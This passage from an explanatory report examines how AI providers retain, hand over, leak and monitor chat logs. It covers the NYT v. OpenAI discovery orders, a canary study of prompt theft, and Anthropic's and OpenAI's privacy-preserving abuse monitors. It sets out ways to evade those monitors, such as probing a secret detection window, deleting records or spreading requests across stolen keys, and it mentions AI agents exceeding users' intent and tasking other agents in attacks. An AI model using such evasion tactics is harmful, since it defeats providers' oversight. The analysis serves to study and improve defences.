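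On 9 October 2025, Wang approved an agreement between OpenAI and the publishers that ended the company's general duty to preserve new logs as of 26 September. OpenAI still had to keep the logs it had already set aside, except those of requests from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. It also had to go on preserving data from accounts that the publishers had listed by domain. For about four and a half months, therefore, chats that users deleted disappeared from view but stayed in OpenAI's storage.

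### The order to hand over 20 million conversations

The publishers first proposed a sample of more than 1.4 billion conversations, then asked the court for 120 million, and then accepted OpenAI's offer of 20 million. They chose the conversations from a list of metadata. OpenAI then began to decompress the conversations and de-identify them by removing names, contact details and identifying numbers.

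In October 2025 the publishers asked for the whole sample of 20 million conversations. OpenAI wanted to hand over only those that bore on the publishers' articles. It proposed to find them with search terms and n-gram matching, which looks for runs of words that a chat shares with an article. For everything else, the parties would rely on classifiers that label the kind of use a chat represents without revealing its text. The publishers' expert had estimated that between 0.001% and 0.006% of conversations would contain relevant material, or 200 to 1,200 of the 20 million.

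Wang ordered OpenAI to produce all 20 million logs, and on 3 December she refused to reconsider. She found that the chats containing copied text were relevant to the publishers' claims, and the others to OpenAI's defence. OpenAI argues that its use of the articles was fair use, an American doctrine that permits some copying without a licence. Its argument relies partly on the many uses of ChatGPT that have nothing to do with news. Wang acknowledged that users' privacy interests were sincere but considered the burden on them minimal. OpenAI had already reduced tens of billions of logs to 20 million and was de-identifying them, and a protective order limited who could see them.

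OpenAI objected that de-identification leaves in private details that don't directly identify anyone, such as source code, a medical history or a trading strategy. It also cited a 2006 case in which America Online published the search queries of 650,000 users without their names, and two Times reporters identified one of them. The Times had successfully resisted handing over its own staff's chatbot logs by citing reporters' legal privilege to protect their work, but ChatGPT users had no lawyer in the case to make a similar argument for them.

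OpenAI's main precedent was *S.E.C. v. Rajaratnam*, a 2010 appeal ruling in an insider-trading case. The court held that a judge should not have ordered the release of thousands of wiretapped phone calls without first limiting it to the relevant ones, and that a protective order did not fix this. The comparison is good but incomplete, because callers on a tapped line don't know they are being recorded, whereas ChatGPT users type their messages into a company's service. Still, few of those users can have expected newspapers' lawyers to read their messages.

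Stein upheld Wang's orders on 5 January 2026, rejecting OpenAI's complaint that she had failed to weigh users' privacy properly. He also accepted her refusal to let OpenAI run a search and hand over only the matches, as ABA Journal reported in *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation*. Matching runs of words finds copied sentences but can miss a close paraphrase, and the publishers would have had to trust the company they were suing to design and run much of the search. Their need to see 20 million conversations in full is harder to accept, since they estimate that more than 99.99% contain none of their material.

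Sampling protects individual conversations better than it protects people with many saved conversations. If OpenAI held 20 billion conversations and drew 20 million at random, each conversation would have a one in 1,000 chance of being in the sample, but someone with 1,000 saved conversations would have a 63% chance of having at least one in it.

In March 2026 Wang ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million logs, on top of the first 20 million, from the period before it introduced a filter to block regurgitation, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026). In a music publishers' case against Anthropic, a California court ordered the company to produce a whole sample of five million records. Wang cited that order as a model, though OpenAI replied that Anthropic had offered the sample voluntarily.

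### The request for sanctions

By January 2026 the publishers were also asking for penalties and for chats that OpenAI had deleted. They alleged that OpenAI had destroyed about a third of its chats in the month after the Times sued (Belanger, 2026, *News orgs win fight to access 20M ChatGPT logs*). Wang put off a decision on penalties in March. On 9 July the Times, the Daily News and 15 other media organisations filed a full motion accusing OpenAI of acting in bad faith (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026).

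The motion mainly accuses OpenAI of deleting billions of output logs or making them unsearchable, and of spending two years hiding its ability to search its logs and training data for the publishers' work. The publishers say they learned of this only when they questioned an OpenAI witness, Vincent Monaco, for a second time, after the court found that he was unprepared for the first session. ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *OpenAI faces discovery sanctions motion by New York Times* (2026) quotes the passage.

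If the second accusation is right, it undermines OpenAI's explanation of why the parties needed a sample. Both sides could be partly right if the tools worked only on data that OpenAI had not yet compressed, but OpenAI would still have to explain why it didn't mention the tools.

In *NYT Motion for Sanctions v. OpenAI* (2026), the publishers ask the court to treat it as established that the logs show substantial regurgitation, to bar OpenAI from arguing otherwise, and to tell the jury that OpenAI deleted billions of logs. These requests rest on Rule 37(e) of the federal court rules, which covers electronic evidence that a party should have preserved but did not. If the court finds that the loss hurt the other side, it may order whatever is needed to repair the harm. It may impose the harshest measures, such as telling jurors to presume that the lost evidence was unfavourable, only if it finds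 that the party meant to deprive its opponent of the evidence.

Intent will be difficult to prove from deletion alone, because OpenAI had promised users that it would delete their chats and could have been keeping that promise. But a company must normally start preserving relevant evidence once it can foresee a lawsuit, even without a judge's order, and OpenAI was already being sued by the end of December 2023. Much therefore depends on whether that duty covered chats that users had deleted.

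### Police and government demands

Police usually want one person's chats rather than a sample of everyone's. In the United States they generally need a judge's warrant to obtain the content of stored messages, while a subpoena, which is easier to get, is enough for basic account details. Congress wrote these rules in 1986 for email and telephone companies, so lawyers can argue about how well they fit chatbots. In an emergency, such as a threat to someone's life, police can ask a provider for data without a warrant or subpoena, and the provider may agree. OpenAI counted 28 such requests from governments in the first half of 2026, but that number excludes warrants and subpoenas, so it is a poor guide to how often police obtain chats.

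What the police can obtain depends on what the provider still has. They can ask an American communications provider to preserve existing records for 90 days while they apply for a warrant, but if logs expire after 30 days, a request made on day 31 may be too late. Under zero data retention (ZDR), there may never be any text to hand over, although metadata and any flagged exchanges the provider kept would remain. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) describes storage in which the customer controls the encryption keys. If a business uses it, investigators would probably have to go to the customer for readable text.

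### Logs left open and logs stolen from suppliers

Deleting logs quickly gives little protection if a stranger can read them as they arrive. In 2025 researchers found an unprotected server belonging to Vyro AI, a Pakistani company whose image and chat apps claim more than 150 million downloads. It exposed 116 gigabytes of live logs, including users' prompts and the tokens that keep them logged in. According to Cybernews' *Millions could be exposed as AI chatbots spill data*, the server held only two to seven days of logs at a time. But search engines that index internet-connected devices had listed it in mid-February, and the researchers found it on 22 April. Anyone who copied the logs every couple of days over those nine weeks would have collected nearly all of them.

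Metadata can leak through a supplier that never handles a prompt. In November 2025 an intruder copied data about OpenAI's API customers from Mixpanel, a web analytics company that OpenAI used. The data included names, email addresses, approximate locations and organisation identifiers, but no prompts or answers, according to Shrivastava (2025), *OpenAI API's analytics provider faces data breach*. Zero data retention (ZDR) would not have kept a customer out of that dataset, because it covers only content. A fraudster could use a list of the people who manage a company's AI account to write them convincing emails.

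### Two million prompts with bait inside

On 19 November 2026 the security company Dragos published the results of a test of what happens to prompts after they leave a customer. From July to November, a team led by its chief research officer, HD Moore, sent nearly two million prompts to AI services. Each contained a unique secret, such as a web address that nobody else knew or a working key to a decoy AWS account, so if anyone later used it, the team knew which request had leaked. Cybernews' *AI routers are leaking your passwords. Here's the proof* quotes the team's findings at length.

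Many of the requests passed through routers, services that give developers one account for hundreds of models and forward each request to a company that runs the chosen model, often the one with the lowest price. A request can pass through several companies, and each can read it. The team traced about 2,000 such routes. According to *Dragos Canary Study* (McDaniel, 2026), one router was forwarding traffic to a marketplace it had not disclosed, and several hundred routes ran through a system that nobody could identify. McDaniel works for a company that sells software for catching leaked passwords, but the account agrees with the others on the main numbers.

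The bait exposed break-ins at at least three companies that host models, none of which had known about them. Thieves took a couple of hundred AWS keys, tried some of them within hours and made tens of thousands of calls with them. They also tried to switch on AI models in the decoy accounts and to add their own users so they could get back in later. Some of the stolen prompts came from requests that the host had rejected before any model ran. UA.News' *Study finds secret leaks in AI service chains* reports that Moore inferred the thieves were copying traffic as it entered the system. A host's promise to delete prompts after answering them does not protect against someone who copies them on arrival.

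Prompts also leaked without break-ins. Some resellers kept customers' prompts using ordinary logging features, which Moore's team established by sending identical requests to the same model through different resellers. Systems belonging to a Chinese AI laboratory opened the secret web addresses in more than half of the requests sent to its models. The share was about two-thirds for requests marked for ZDR or no data collection, so the setting evidently didn't prevent this. The laboratory may have ignored the setting, or a company along the route may not have passed it on. Visits days or weeks after a request show that someone had kept the address, whereas a model or safety scanner might open a link immediately for innocent reasons. One address was opened from China 24 days after the only request that contained it, according to Techno-Science's *Secrets entrusted to AI exploited by strangers*.

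OpenRouter, a popular router, responded by removing three hosting companies and withdrawing the zero-data-retention (ZDR) label from 125 endpoints until they pass new checks. Some of these endpoints lost the label only as a precaution. Network Security Magazine's *OpenRouter Drops 3 Providers After Researchers Catch Months of Prompt Theft* reports that neither OpenRouter nor Dragos named the three companies. ENTER.CO's *OpenRouter expulsa a tres proveedores de IA por filtrar prompts y claves* names them as Together AI, Phala and Novita, and summarises what each has admitted.

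| Company | What went wrong | Would deleting logs promptly have helped? |
|---|---|---|
| Together AI | An AI coding agent exposed a password, and an outsider downloaded stored samples of prompts from June and July | Yes, because the outsider took stored copies |
| Phala | An attacker took over a server that was processing requests on 21 and 22 October, and possibly until 8 November | Probably not, because the attacker could read requests as they arrived |
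| Novita | A routing error sent some requests to MiniMax between 28 May and 11 November | No, because another company received the text |

A ZDR promise therefore protects against only some of the ways prompts leak, and it binds only the company that makes it. The study is weaker evidence about customers who deal directly with a large provider. It found failures among hosts, resellers and one Chinese laboratory, but did not show that OpenAI's or Anthropic's own ZDR arrangements fail. Moore suggests going straight to a major provider as one of the safer options. The true number of leaks could be higher, because the method detects only thieves who use what they steal and would miss anyone who copied the prompts and only read them.

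Software can strip passwords and keys from a prompt before it leaves the customer's systems, since they follow recognisable patterns. It would do little to protect the doctor's letter that the insurer's claims handler pasted in, because the sensitive part is ordinary prose.

### When the evidence is gone

When a provider deletes a log, thieves can't steal it and newspapers can't demand it, but an injured person can't use it as evidence either. Suppose the assistant's summary of the doctor's letter leaves out a diagnosis, the insurer rejects the claim, and the patient sues 18 months later. By then the provider's ordinary log has long expired. An expert could send the letter to the model again, but the model might write a different summary, or the provider might have retired it. Unless the insurer kept its own log, nobody can prove what its staff read.

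The company that decides how long to keep the record may have the most to lose from it. Routine deletion before anyone threatens to sue is usually lawful, so a short retention period can remove evidence of harm without anyone intending it. Regulators can lose evidence this way too, just as patients can. The EU will require six months of logs for high-risk systems, but that period would have ended a year before this patient went to court.

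In 2024 the security company Permiso investigated cases in which criminals had stolen businesses' AWS credentials and used them to run language models. None of the businesses had turned on full logging, which was off by default, so they could not tell what the thieves had used the models for. Permiso then leaked its own key with logging turned on. Within minutes an online sex-chat service was using it, and over two days the service made more than 75,000 successful requests. Some involved child sexual abuse, according to Krebs on Security's *A Single Cloud Compromise Can Feed an Army of AI Sex Bots* (2024). Without such a log, a business would struggle to show the police or its customers that somebody else had made those requests.

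In the Tumbler Ridge case, the shooter's chats are central to the families' claim that OpenAI saw a credible threat and kept quiet. If OpenAI had erased those chats within a month of banning her first account, the families would have had only its employees' recollections, and OpenAI would have lost its best way to show that its reviewers saw no imminent plan.

Keeping everyone's chats for years in case someone is hurt would be drastic, and others might end up reading them, as the publishers' 20 million conversations show. Maatman and colleagues advise companies to build systems that can pause deletion for a particular user, region or product. A provider could use such a system to stop deleting one person's conversations as soon as that person, or a relative, complains of harm. Other people's chats would still expire as usual, but the pause would come too late for anyone who recognised the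 harm only after the log had been deleted.

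## Can misuse be tracked over time if the provider keeps no logs?

A provider can detect misuse spread over many requests without keeping the logs itself, as long as someone else keeps them and the provider's software can read them. In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI each designed a system in which a business customer can hold the logs in its own storage while automated software searches them for suspicious patterns. Neither company has published enough for outsiders to confirm that its staff can't see the content. Both systems also leave much of the investigating to the customer, which should work well when a thief is using the customer's account but badly when the customer is misusing the model.

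### From the June rule to the November beta

Anthropic's rule of 9 June 2026 requires logs to be kept for 30 days for its covered models, which were then Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. An organisation with zero data retention (ZDR) could turn on logging for one workspace, a subdivision of its account, and keep ZDR in the others. Anthropic's API rejected requests to Fable 5 from workspaces without logging. The insurer could keep summarising doctors' letters with an older model under ZDR, but to use Fable 5 it had to let Anthropic keep the letters for 30 days. For customers who bought Claude through Amazon Bedrock or Google Cloud, the cloud company held the logs instead.

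Anthropic later acknowledged that many businesses accepted the security argument but still couldn't use the models. To add another company that stores sensitive data, they had to notify their own customers and rewrite contracts. Some also work under rules about who may read privileged legal material or drug-safety reports. Anthropic had predicted in a mid-August risk report, quoted by Axios, that the rule would be unpopular and could damage its business, "especially if competitors do not follow", but called it essential for catching attacks that span several requests.

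OpenAI did not follow, and on 19 August it previewed Private Safety Processing, which it presented as a way to keep offering zero data retention on its most advanced models. The Wall Street Journal saw this as an attempt to win over Anthropic's unhappy customers, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention*. Both companies agreed, though, that some attacks show up only across several conversations.

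On 1 September Anthropic announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS), which it had designed with more than 100 customers, including large American banks. Until EFS was ready, eligible customers would get ZDR on Fable 5 and 5.1. This is hard to reconcile with the claim, made only weeks earlier, that the logs were essential. Anthropic may have reasoned that large, well-known companies were unlikely to attack anyone, but it had also given stolen business credentials as a reason for keeping logs, and an attacker with a bank's stolen key is dangerous even if the bank is trustworthy. For those customers, Anthropic seems to have accepted a gap in its monitoring for several months.

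EFS entered public beta on 23 November. OpenAI had begun rolling out Private Safety Processing in September, according to *OpenAI тестирует ИИ с защитой корпоративных запросов прямо во время обработки* (2026), a Russian news report.

### A request under Enterprise Frontier Safeguards

Suppose the insurer moves its claims assistant to Fable 5 under EFS. It sets aside space in its own Amazon or Google cloud storage and configures a workspace to use it. When a claims handler pastes in a doctor's letter, Anthropic's live classifiers check the exchange as usual. Abdullahi explains in *Anthropic’s Claude Misuse Beta* that Anthropic then writes an encrypted record of the exchange to the insurer's storage and promptly deletes its temporary copy. The insurer must keep these records for 30 days.

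The insurer controls the encryption key, but its staff can't read the records directly. Anthropic stores them in a protected format it calls Sealed Safety Data, and they can include the model's reasoning as well as the prompt and answer, according to Exame's *Empresas poderão usar o Claude sem deixar dados com a Anthropic* (2026). Anthropic may seal them because a readable archive of Claude's reasoning would be very useful to anyone training a rival model.

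Automated software then searches the stored records for attempts to develop cyber or biological weapons, signs that someone is using stolen credentials, and AI agents that go beyond what their users intended. Jon Turow, who heads safeguards for Anthropic's most advanced models, described "occasional 15-minute scans" to Metz in *Anthropic introduces zero data retention option for firms using advanced AI*. As an example of what such scans might catch, Anthropic gives an operation against about 50 organisations, in which an AI agent gave attack tasks to other agents and kept stolen credentials from one session to the next.

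When the software finds a suspicious pattern, it creates a Safety Case that lists the category of harm, the status of the case and the IDs of the flagged transcripts. It contains no prompts or answers. The insurer's security team can load the case into the software it already uses to manage alerts. The team is then supposed to review the flagged conversations and report to Anthropic within seven days. Anthropic also receives an alert and monitoring metadata, but Turow says the company can't open the related data.

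An ID number helps only if the team can find the conversation. The team can't read the sealed records directly, so it would probably have to search the insurer's own log. A company that chose ZDR so that no copy would exist anywhere might get an alert about a conversation that none of its staff can read, unless Anthropic gives it a way to unseal the flagged records.

Customers can choose separately whether to use storage in their own cloud, customer-managed keys and fully automated review. A company that objects only to Anthropic's employees reading its documents could therefore leave the logs with Anthropic and turn off human review. Anthropic charges nothing for EFS, but customers pay their cloud provider for the storage.

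### A request under Private Safety Processing

In the version of OpenAI's system for zero data retention (ZDR), the customer's content stays on infrastructure that the customer controls. OpenAI is also developing a version in which it stores the content, encrypted with keys that the customer controls and OpenAI's staff don't have. In both versions, automated software examines related exchanges together. If it finds a risk, the customer gets the full alert, and OpenAI gets only the category and severity.

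OpenAI can use that signal to decide whether to act against the customer, without its staff seeing the content. A customer who thinks the alert is wrong can investigate it in its own records and choose to share material with OpenAI in an appeal. The appeal is a weak point in the privacy promise. Flags for rare harms are often wrong, so some honest customers will probably face restrictions. A hospital in that position might have to choose between keeping patients' records private and showing them to OpenAI to get its access back.

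OpenAI promised to publish a technical white paper in September. No public copy seems to have appeared by early December, so the August announcement is still the main description of how the system works. The Next Web noted in August that until the paper came out, nobody outside OpenAI could check that the system finds patterns across exchanges without any employee reading them.

The table compares the two systems with Anthropic's original rule. The EFS column assumes that the customer has chosen all three options.

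| | Anthropic's June rule | Enterprise Frontier Safeguards | Private Safety Processing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who stores the content | Anthropic or the cloud company | The customer | The customer, or OpenAI in a version under development |
| Who controls the encryption keys | Anthropic or the cloud company, unless the customer supplies a key | The customer | The customer, if OpenAI stores the content |
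| How long the content is kept | 30 days, or longer if flagged | 30 days | Not announced |
| What the provider gets when the system flags something | Access to the text for approved reviewers | An alert and metadata | A category and severity |
| Who reviews flagged conversations | Approved reviewers | The customer | The customer |

### Features that stop working

EFS covers requests through Anthropic's Messages API, the standard way for software to send Claude a prompt. It excludes new batch jobs and Claude Managed Agents, Anthropic's service for hosting agents, because both require Anthropic to store data. If the insurer supplies its own key, it also can't use structured outputs with covered models, so an assistant that fills in a fixed claims template would need redesigning.

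As under the older form of ZDR, some other features still work but aren't covered. For example, when Claude runs code on Anthropic's servers, Anthropic can keep the data from it for up to 30 days. Recent versions of Claude's web search tool filter their results by running code, so according to Anthropic they aren't eligible for EFS unless the developer changes a setting. A developer could easily miss this, and then letting the claims assistant look up a drug name could leave data with Anthropic that the insurer believed was only in its own cloud.

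Workspaces in Anthropic's HIPAA mode, which is for organisations that handle American patients' health records, can't use EFS. Anthropic lists health care among the industries it consulted, so this exclusion may not last.

OpenAI's exception for suspected child sexual abuse material also remains. Anthropic's documentation doesn't exempt EFS from its two-year rule for flagged exchanges. However, Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* that neither Anthropic nor its cloud partners retain copies once the data has reached the customer's storage. Both could be true if the two-year rule applies only to the older form of ZDR, or to exchanges that a live classifier flags before the transfer. Customers should ask which exchanges the rule covers before they sign.

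Neither system helps consumers. People who use ChatGPT or Claude on a personal plan keep their existing terms.

### Is this zero retention?

The term is accurate about the provider's copy of the content but misleading about everything else. In September, CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* described the change as the end of the requirement, which was true for customers who received ZDR in the meantime. Under EFS, however, the requirement still applies, and Anthropic has moved the logs to the customer's cloud.

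Under the original form of ZDR, a business could arrange for no copy of its prompts to be stored anywhere. Under EFS it must keep a 30-day archive, which gives thieves another target and which opponents in a lawsuit may be able to demand. But the provider would have much less to hand over if it received an order like the one that made OpenAI produce 20 million conversations.

The new archive is also vulnerable to the crime that Anthropic mentions most often. A stolen API key wouldn't give a thief access to the archive, but a thief who took control of the insurer's whole cloud account, as one suspected ShinyHunters affiliate did to a victim in about three hours, could delete the incriminating records. The insurer could reduce this risk by putting the archive in a separate cloud account with different administrators. Sealing the records should at least stop the thief from reading them.

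Sanchit Vir Gogia, chief analyst at Greyhound Research, told the Chinese trade publication CBINEWS in a comment on OpenAI's preview that a system cannot detect behaviour over time unless it stores some information (*OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用*, 2026). He therefore saw the dispute as being about how much raw content must be kept alongside the alerts, and who holds it. In August, Anthropic wanted enough content to investigate cases itself, while OpenAI wanted the customer to hold the case and the provider to hold the alert. Anthropic has since moved most of the way to OpenAI's position.

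Gogia also argued that zero data retention moves the work of investigation without removing it. This is a real burden for customers. In September, Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* told security chiefs that they would now have to staff the queue of alerts. A bank with a large security team may prefer that. Wells Fargo's security chief, Munish Kumar Sharma, welcomed the division of labour: "We keep custody of our data while Anthropic operates the detection." A ten-person software company would find it much harder to review every alert within a week.

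### A time window that nobody outside knows

Anthropic says its software examines a rolling window of the most recent traffic records, but it doesn't say how long the window is. Customers keep records for 30 days, so the window can hardly be longer than that, but it could be much shorter. The length matters because a 30-day window would probably catch someone who misuses the model slowly, while a 7-day window would almost always miss them. Help Net Security also noted that Anthropic argued for storing data "for a meaningful period of time" without showing that detection needs 30 days.

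Keeping the window's length secret makes sense, because an attacker who knew it was ten days could space out suspicious requests to avoid detection. But EFS sends its alerts to the customer, so an abusive customer could work out the window by making a few suspicious requests close together, then repeating them at wider and wider intervals until the alerts stopped. Anthropic would also receive the alerts and might notice the experiment. Even so, secrecy protects better against a thief who can't see the alerts than against a customer who can.

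Honest customers also lose something, because they can't tell whether storing records for the full 30 days is worthwhile. If the software only ever looked back three days, the other 27 days of records would add little to routine detection, though Anthropic could still search them for an attack it had only just learned to recognise. A European insurer that had to justify the period under the GDPR could say that Anthropic requires 30 days, but it would struggle to explain why that is necessary.

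OpenAI's August post doesn't say how long customers must keep their content or how far back the software looks.

According to *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic’s Data Retention Policies*, anyone who sends private data to an AI service deserves to know where the company stores it, how long it keeps it and what it does with it. For Private Safety Processing, OpenAI has fully explained only where it stores the data.

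### How could a customer check that nobody looks?

Customers who manage their own encryption key can check some of the promise. The key sits in their own account with Amazon, Google or Microsoft. Anthropic's software encrypts each batch of data with a temporary key, then uses the customer's key service to lock, or "wrap", that temporary key. To read the data later, the software needs the service to unwrap it. According to Anthropic, the cloud company records every wrap and unwrap in the customer's audit log.

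The customer can also disable the key, and within about an hour Anthropic can no longer decrypt the data, according to Anthropic's *Customer-managed encryption keys*. A customer can never remove or replace a key once it has attached one, and if the key is deleted, Anthropic can't recover the data. The key doesn't protect anything stored before it took effect. An earlier version of *Customer-managed encryption keys* warned that a customer who gave access to an impostor's identifier instead of Anthropic's could expose its own data.

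But an audit log can't show what happened to the text after the software decrypted it. The monitoring software has to read everything in order to search it, so the log will be full of legitimate entries. If an Anthropic engineer altered the software to copy some of the text, the log might look the same. The one-hour delay also suggests that the software can keep an unwrapped key for a while, and it might read data during that time without creating a new entry. OpenAI's statement that its staff have no copy of the keys has the same limitation, because its staff write the software that uses the keys.

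Confidential computing is meant to solve this problem. The provider runs its software inside a part of the processor that the machine's owner can't inspect, and the hardware keeps the memory encrypted. Customers can check what is running there through remote attestation, which works roughly as follows:

1. The chip computes a fingerprint of the software loaded into the protected area.
2. It signs the fingerprint with a secret key that the manufacturer built into the chip.
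3. The customer's system checks the signature and compares the fingerprint with that of a version it has approved.
4. If they match, the customer's system releases the encryption key to that software and to nothing else.

With this method, if an engineer altered the monitoring software, its fingerprint would change and the customer's system would not release the key. The customer would no longer have to rely on the provider's promise about its staff.

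OpenAI's August post about Private Safety Processing doesn't mention confidential computing. The company is testing that technique in a separate product, Private Inference, which keeps prompts and answers encrypted in memory while the model works on them. *OpenAI Starts Testing Private Inference* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the company announced the product on 29 September and began a small trial on 25 November. In late November OpenAI had not disclosed the technical details, the customers or a launch date, according to *迈出“全民隐私智能”第一步*, a report on the Chinese technology site IT之家. Without something like Private Inference, both companies' systems protect only stored content, so the doctor's letter still passes through the provider's ordinary machines in readable form while the model summarises it.

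Attestation proves which program is running but not that the program is harmless. Suppose an alert can name one of 20 categories and one of five severity levels. It has only 100 possible forms, too few to carry even a sentence of the insurer's text. But the provider writes the detector, so it chooses what the alert means. A detector that looked for mentions of a particular merger, under a category labelled "fraud", would tell the provider which customers were discussing it. To rule this out, the customer or an auditor would have to inspect the detector itself as well as check its fingerprint, and a provider won't want to show its detectors to people who might be trying to evade them.

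Updates make this harder. A provider may need to change a detector within hours of finding a new attack, and every change produces a new fingerprint. If customers approve each version themselves, some will run old detectors for weeks. If they automatically accept any version the provider signs, they are trusting the provider again, though a public record of all signed versions would make a secret change easier to discover later. Sai Deep Tetali, who leads the OpenAI team that builds these systems, lists software updates, appeals, incidents and the question of whom customers still have to trust as open challenges (Tetali, in *Improving Safety with Privacy*). He argues that the technology can still give stronger guarantees than a policy alone, which seems right.

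Outside researchers are more cautious about how well existing systems do this. Apple and Google already use confidential computing for some of their AI services, and *OpenPcc* (2026) argues that both have design flaws that could undermine the privacy they promise. The paper proposes an alternative, so its researchers had a reason to stress the flaws. They also object that the two systems depend on proprietary hardware and can't be adopted by other companies. *private ai clouds are the future of inference*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, accepts that the benefits are real but warns that users still have to trust the chip's manufacturer, the companies that carry the traffic and the abuse-monitoring system itself.

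Customers could also use the Dragos study's method of planting unique web addresses in their own prompts and watching for visits. A visit would suggest that someone had read the text, but a lack of visits would prove little.

### When the customer is the abuser

The new systems suit cases where the customer is a victim. If a thief uses the insurer's key to write malware at four in the morning, the insurer wants to know, and its staff can tell faster than Anthropic whether one of their programmers was working late. The same applies to a dishonest employee or an agent that has started breaking into the company's own databases.

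A customer that is itself attacking others has no such interest. It can review the flagged conversations and report that they were harmless. It also controls the storage and the key, so it could delete records before a scan or disable the key. Anthropic could probably detect crude tampering by comparing the number of stored records with the number of requests it had served. A false explanation would be much harder to detect, because the customer holds the evidence that would disprove it.

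A provider can still learn a good deal from alerts alone. Suppose Anthropic has 1,000 customers on EFS, and each honest one triggers an average of two false alerts a month, at random. The chance that an honest customer triggers ten or more in a month is about 0.005%, so across all 1,000 customers this would happen by accident about once every 21 months. A customer with ten alerts in a month would deserve attention. But a company that tests its clients' security might trigger ten every month, and an abuser could claim to be such a company, as the hackers in the 2025 espionage campaign did. The alerts can show the provider which customer to question, but it needs the text or outside evidence to decide whether the answer is true.

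OpenAI's design explicitly allows it to enforce its rules based on the signal alone. Anthropic's live classifiers and usage policies still apply under EFS. Either provider could tell a customer it suspects to share the flagged conversations or lose access. That would put pressure on an abuser, but it would also force an innocent security company to reveal its clients' secrets. Sending the conversations to an outside auditor bound by confidentiality would be a better compromise.

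Providers limit the risk by choosing who can use these systems. The distillation campaigns and the dating-app studio relied on fake accounts, throwaway organisations and resellers, which would probably not qualify for an arrangement that requires approval. An approved company whose own customers include abusers is a more likely danger. Anthropic says it is working to support outside products built on Claude for customers who are eligible for EFS. If the operator of such a product were careless, Anthropic would have to rely on it to investigate its own paying customers.

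Campaigns that cross several customers are also hard to detect. The French-speaking hacktivist described in Anthropic's September report switched between stolen keys that belonged to different owners. If a detector raises an alert after five suspicious requests from one customer, a thief could make four with each of five companies' keys, 20 in total, without triggering an alert. A provider that held all the logs could compare the prompts and notice that one person had written them. If the logs were locked in the five companies' separate clouds, the provider could still compare the times and network addresses of the requests, but it could compare the prompts only if its software were allowed to combine what it had learned from each archive. That would improve detection, but information derived from a customer's private text would leave that customer's control.

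## How are a live system's rules changed when a new threat appears?

Once a provider finds a new kind of abuse, it can close the accounts responsible within minutes. Other people can still repeat the abuse until the provider changes a rule that applies to everyone. Those rules are in several parts of the service, and some take minutes to change while others take months.

### Where the rules are

The table runs roughly from the fastest place to change a rule to the slowest.

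| Where the rule is | What a change costs | What it can break |
|---|---|---|
| Account and access limits | An investigator's time, or an automatic check | Access for honest customers who share an address or a reseller with an abuser |
| System prompt | A few lines of text, which the model must process with every request | The model's behaviour on unrelated subjects |
| Classifier threshold | One number, plus tests | Harmless requests if the threshold falls, detection if it rises |
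| Classifier definition | A new written policy, or new training examples and hours of computing | Detection of older threats |
| The model's training | Usually a new version of the model | Harmless abilities close to the forbidden subject |
| Published usage policy | Legal drafting, notice to customers, new guidance for reviewers | Products that customers built under the old terms |

Changing the threshold helps only if the classifier already scores the new attack higher than ordinary traffic. If a disguised attack scores no higher than a question about cooking, any threshold that catches the attack will also flag the cooking question.

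A provider's system prompt normally covers only its own apps, because deployers write their own prompts. xAI, which makes the Grok chatbot, also adds a short prompt to API requests, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025). Outsiders can follow some changes to system prompts. Willison noticed that Anthropic had added a paragraph to Claude Fable 5.1's prompt forbidding guidance on making or distributing illegal drugs. But Anthropic doesn't publish the instructions it adds for features such as memory and web search.

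A provider's enforcement can differ from its published policy. Anthropic's policy already covered translations of sexually explicit text when Clio revealed that the classifiers often missed them. A provider can also change enforcement without changing what it forbids, as OpenAI did when it loosened its criteria for referring users to the police.

### Classifiers that read a written policy

A conventional classifier learns a rule from thousands of labelled examples, so the provider has to collect new examples and retrain it to change the rule. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) presents two models, free for anyone to download, that instead take a written policy together with the content to be judged. They reason about how the policy applies and then give a verdict. Because the policy is part of the input, a developer can change the rule by editing the text.

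OpenAI built the method for an internal tool called Safety Reasoner. When OpenAI launches a new model, it often starts with strict policies and adjusts them as it learns what the real risks are. This flexibility takes a lot of computing power, and in some launches safety reasoning has used as much as 16% of all the compute.

The table gives the main test results from OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025). F1 combines precision with recall, the share of harmful content that a classifier catches:

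F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

| Model | Right under every policy at once | F1, OpenAI's 2022 moderation set | F1, ToxicChat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety Reasoner (internal) | 52.2% | 82.8% | 81.3% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 46.3% | 82.9% | 79.3% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 43.6% | 82.9% | 79.9% |
| GPT-5 Thinking | 43.2% | 79.8% | 81.0% |
| gpt-oss-120b, before the policy training | 32.5% | 80.4% | 76.7% |

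The first column is a hard test because a model scores only if its verdict is right under every policy in its prompt. OpenAI doesn't say how many policies that is, but if there were ten and errors were independent, 46.3% would mean getting each policy right about 93% of the time. OpenAI acknowledges that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still do better than a model that reasons from the policy.

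Classifiers of this type may also fail to follow the written rules. Li, Zhao and Xiao (2026), in *LPG*, took content that broke one rule in a list and deleted only that rule, so the correct verdict became "safe". DynaGuard, a classifier built to read policies, changed its verdict in 36% of cases. Qwen3-4B, a small general-purpose model, did so in 64%, or 82% when it reasoned first. Shuffling the rules cut DynaGuard's accuracy from 81.7% to 74.2%.

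Li and colleagues were promoting their own classifier, and they didn't run these two tests on OpenAI's models. Still, a classifier may keep enforcing a rule after the provider drops it, and inserting a rule in the middle of a list might change verdicts under the other rules. A provider can edit a policy in minutes, but then has to test the result.

### Learning from a few observed attacks

Researchers were already studying how to retrain quickly before policy-reading classifiers became common. Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024), in *Rapid Response*, took six known jailbreak methods and assumed that a provider had seen one successful example of each. A language model then wrote about 1,000 imitations for each method, aimed at different harmful goals. The researchers used the imitations in five defences:

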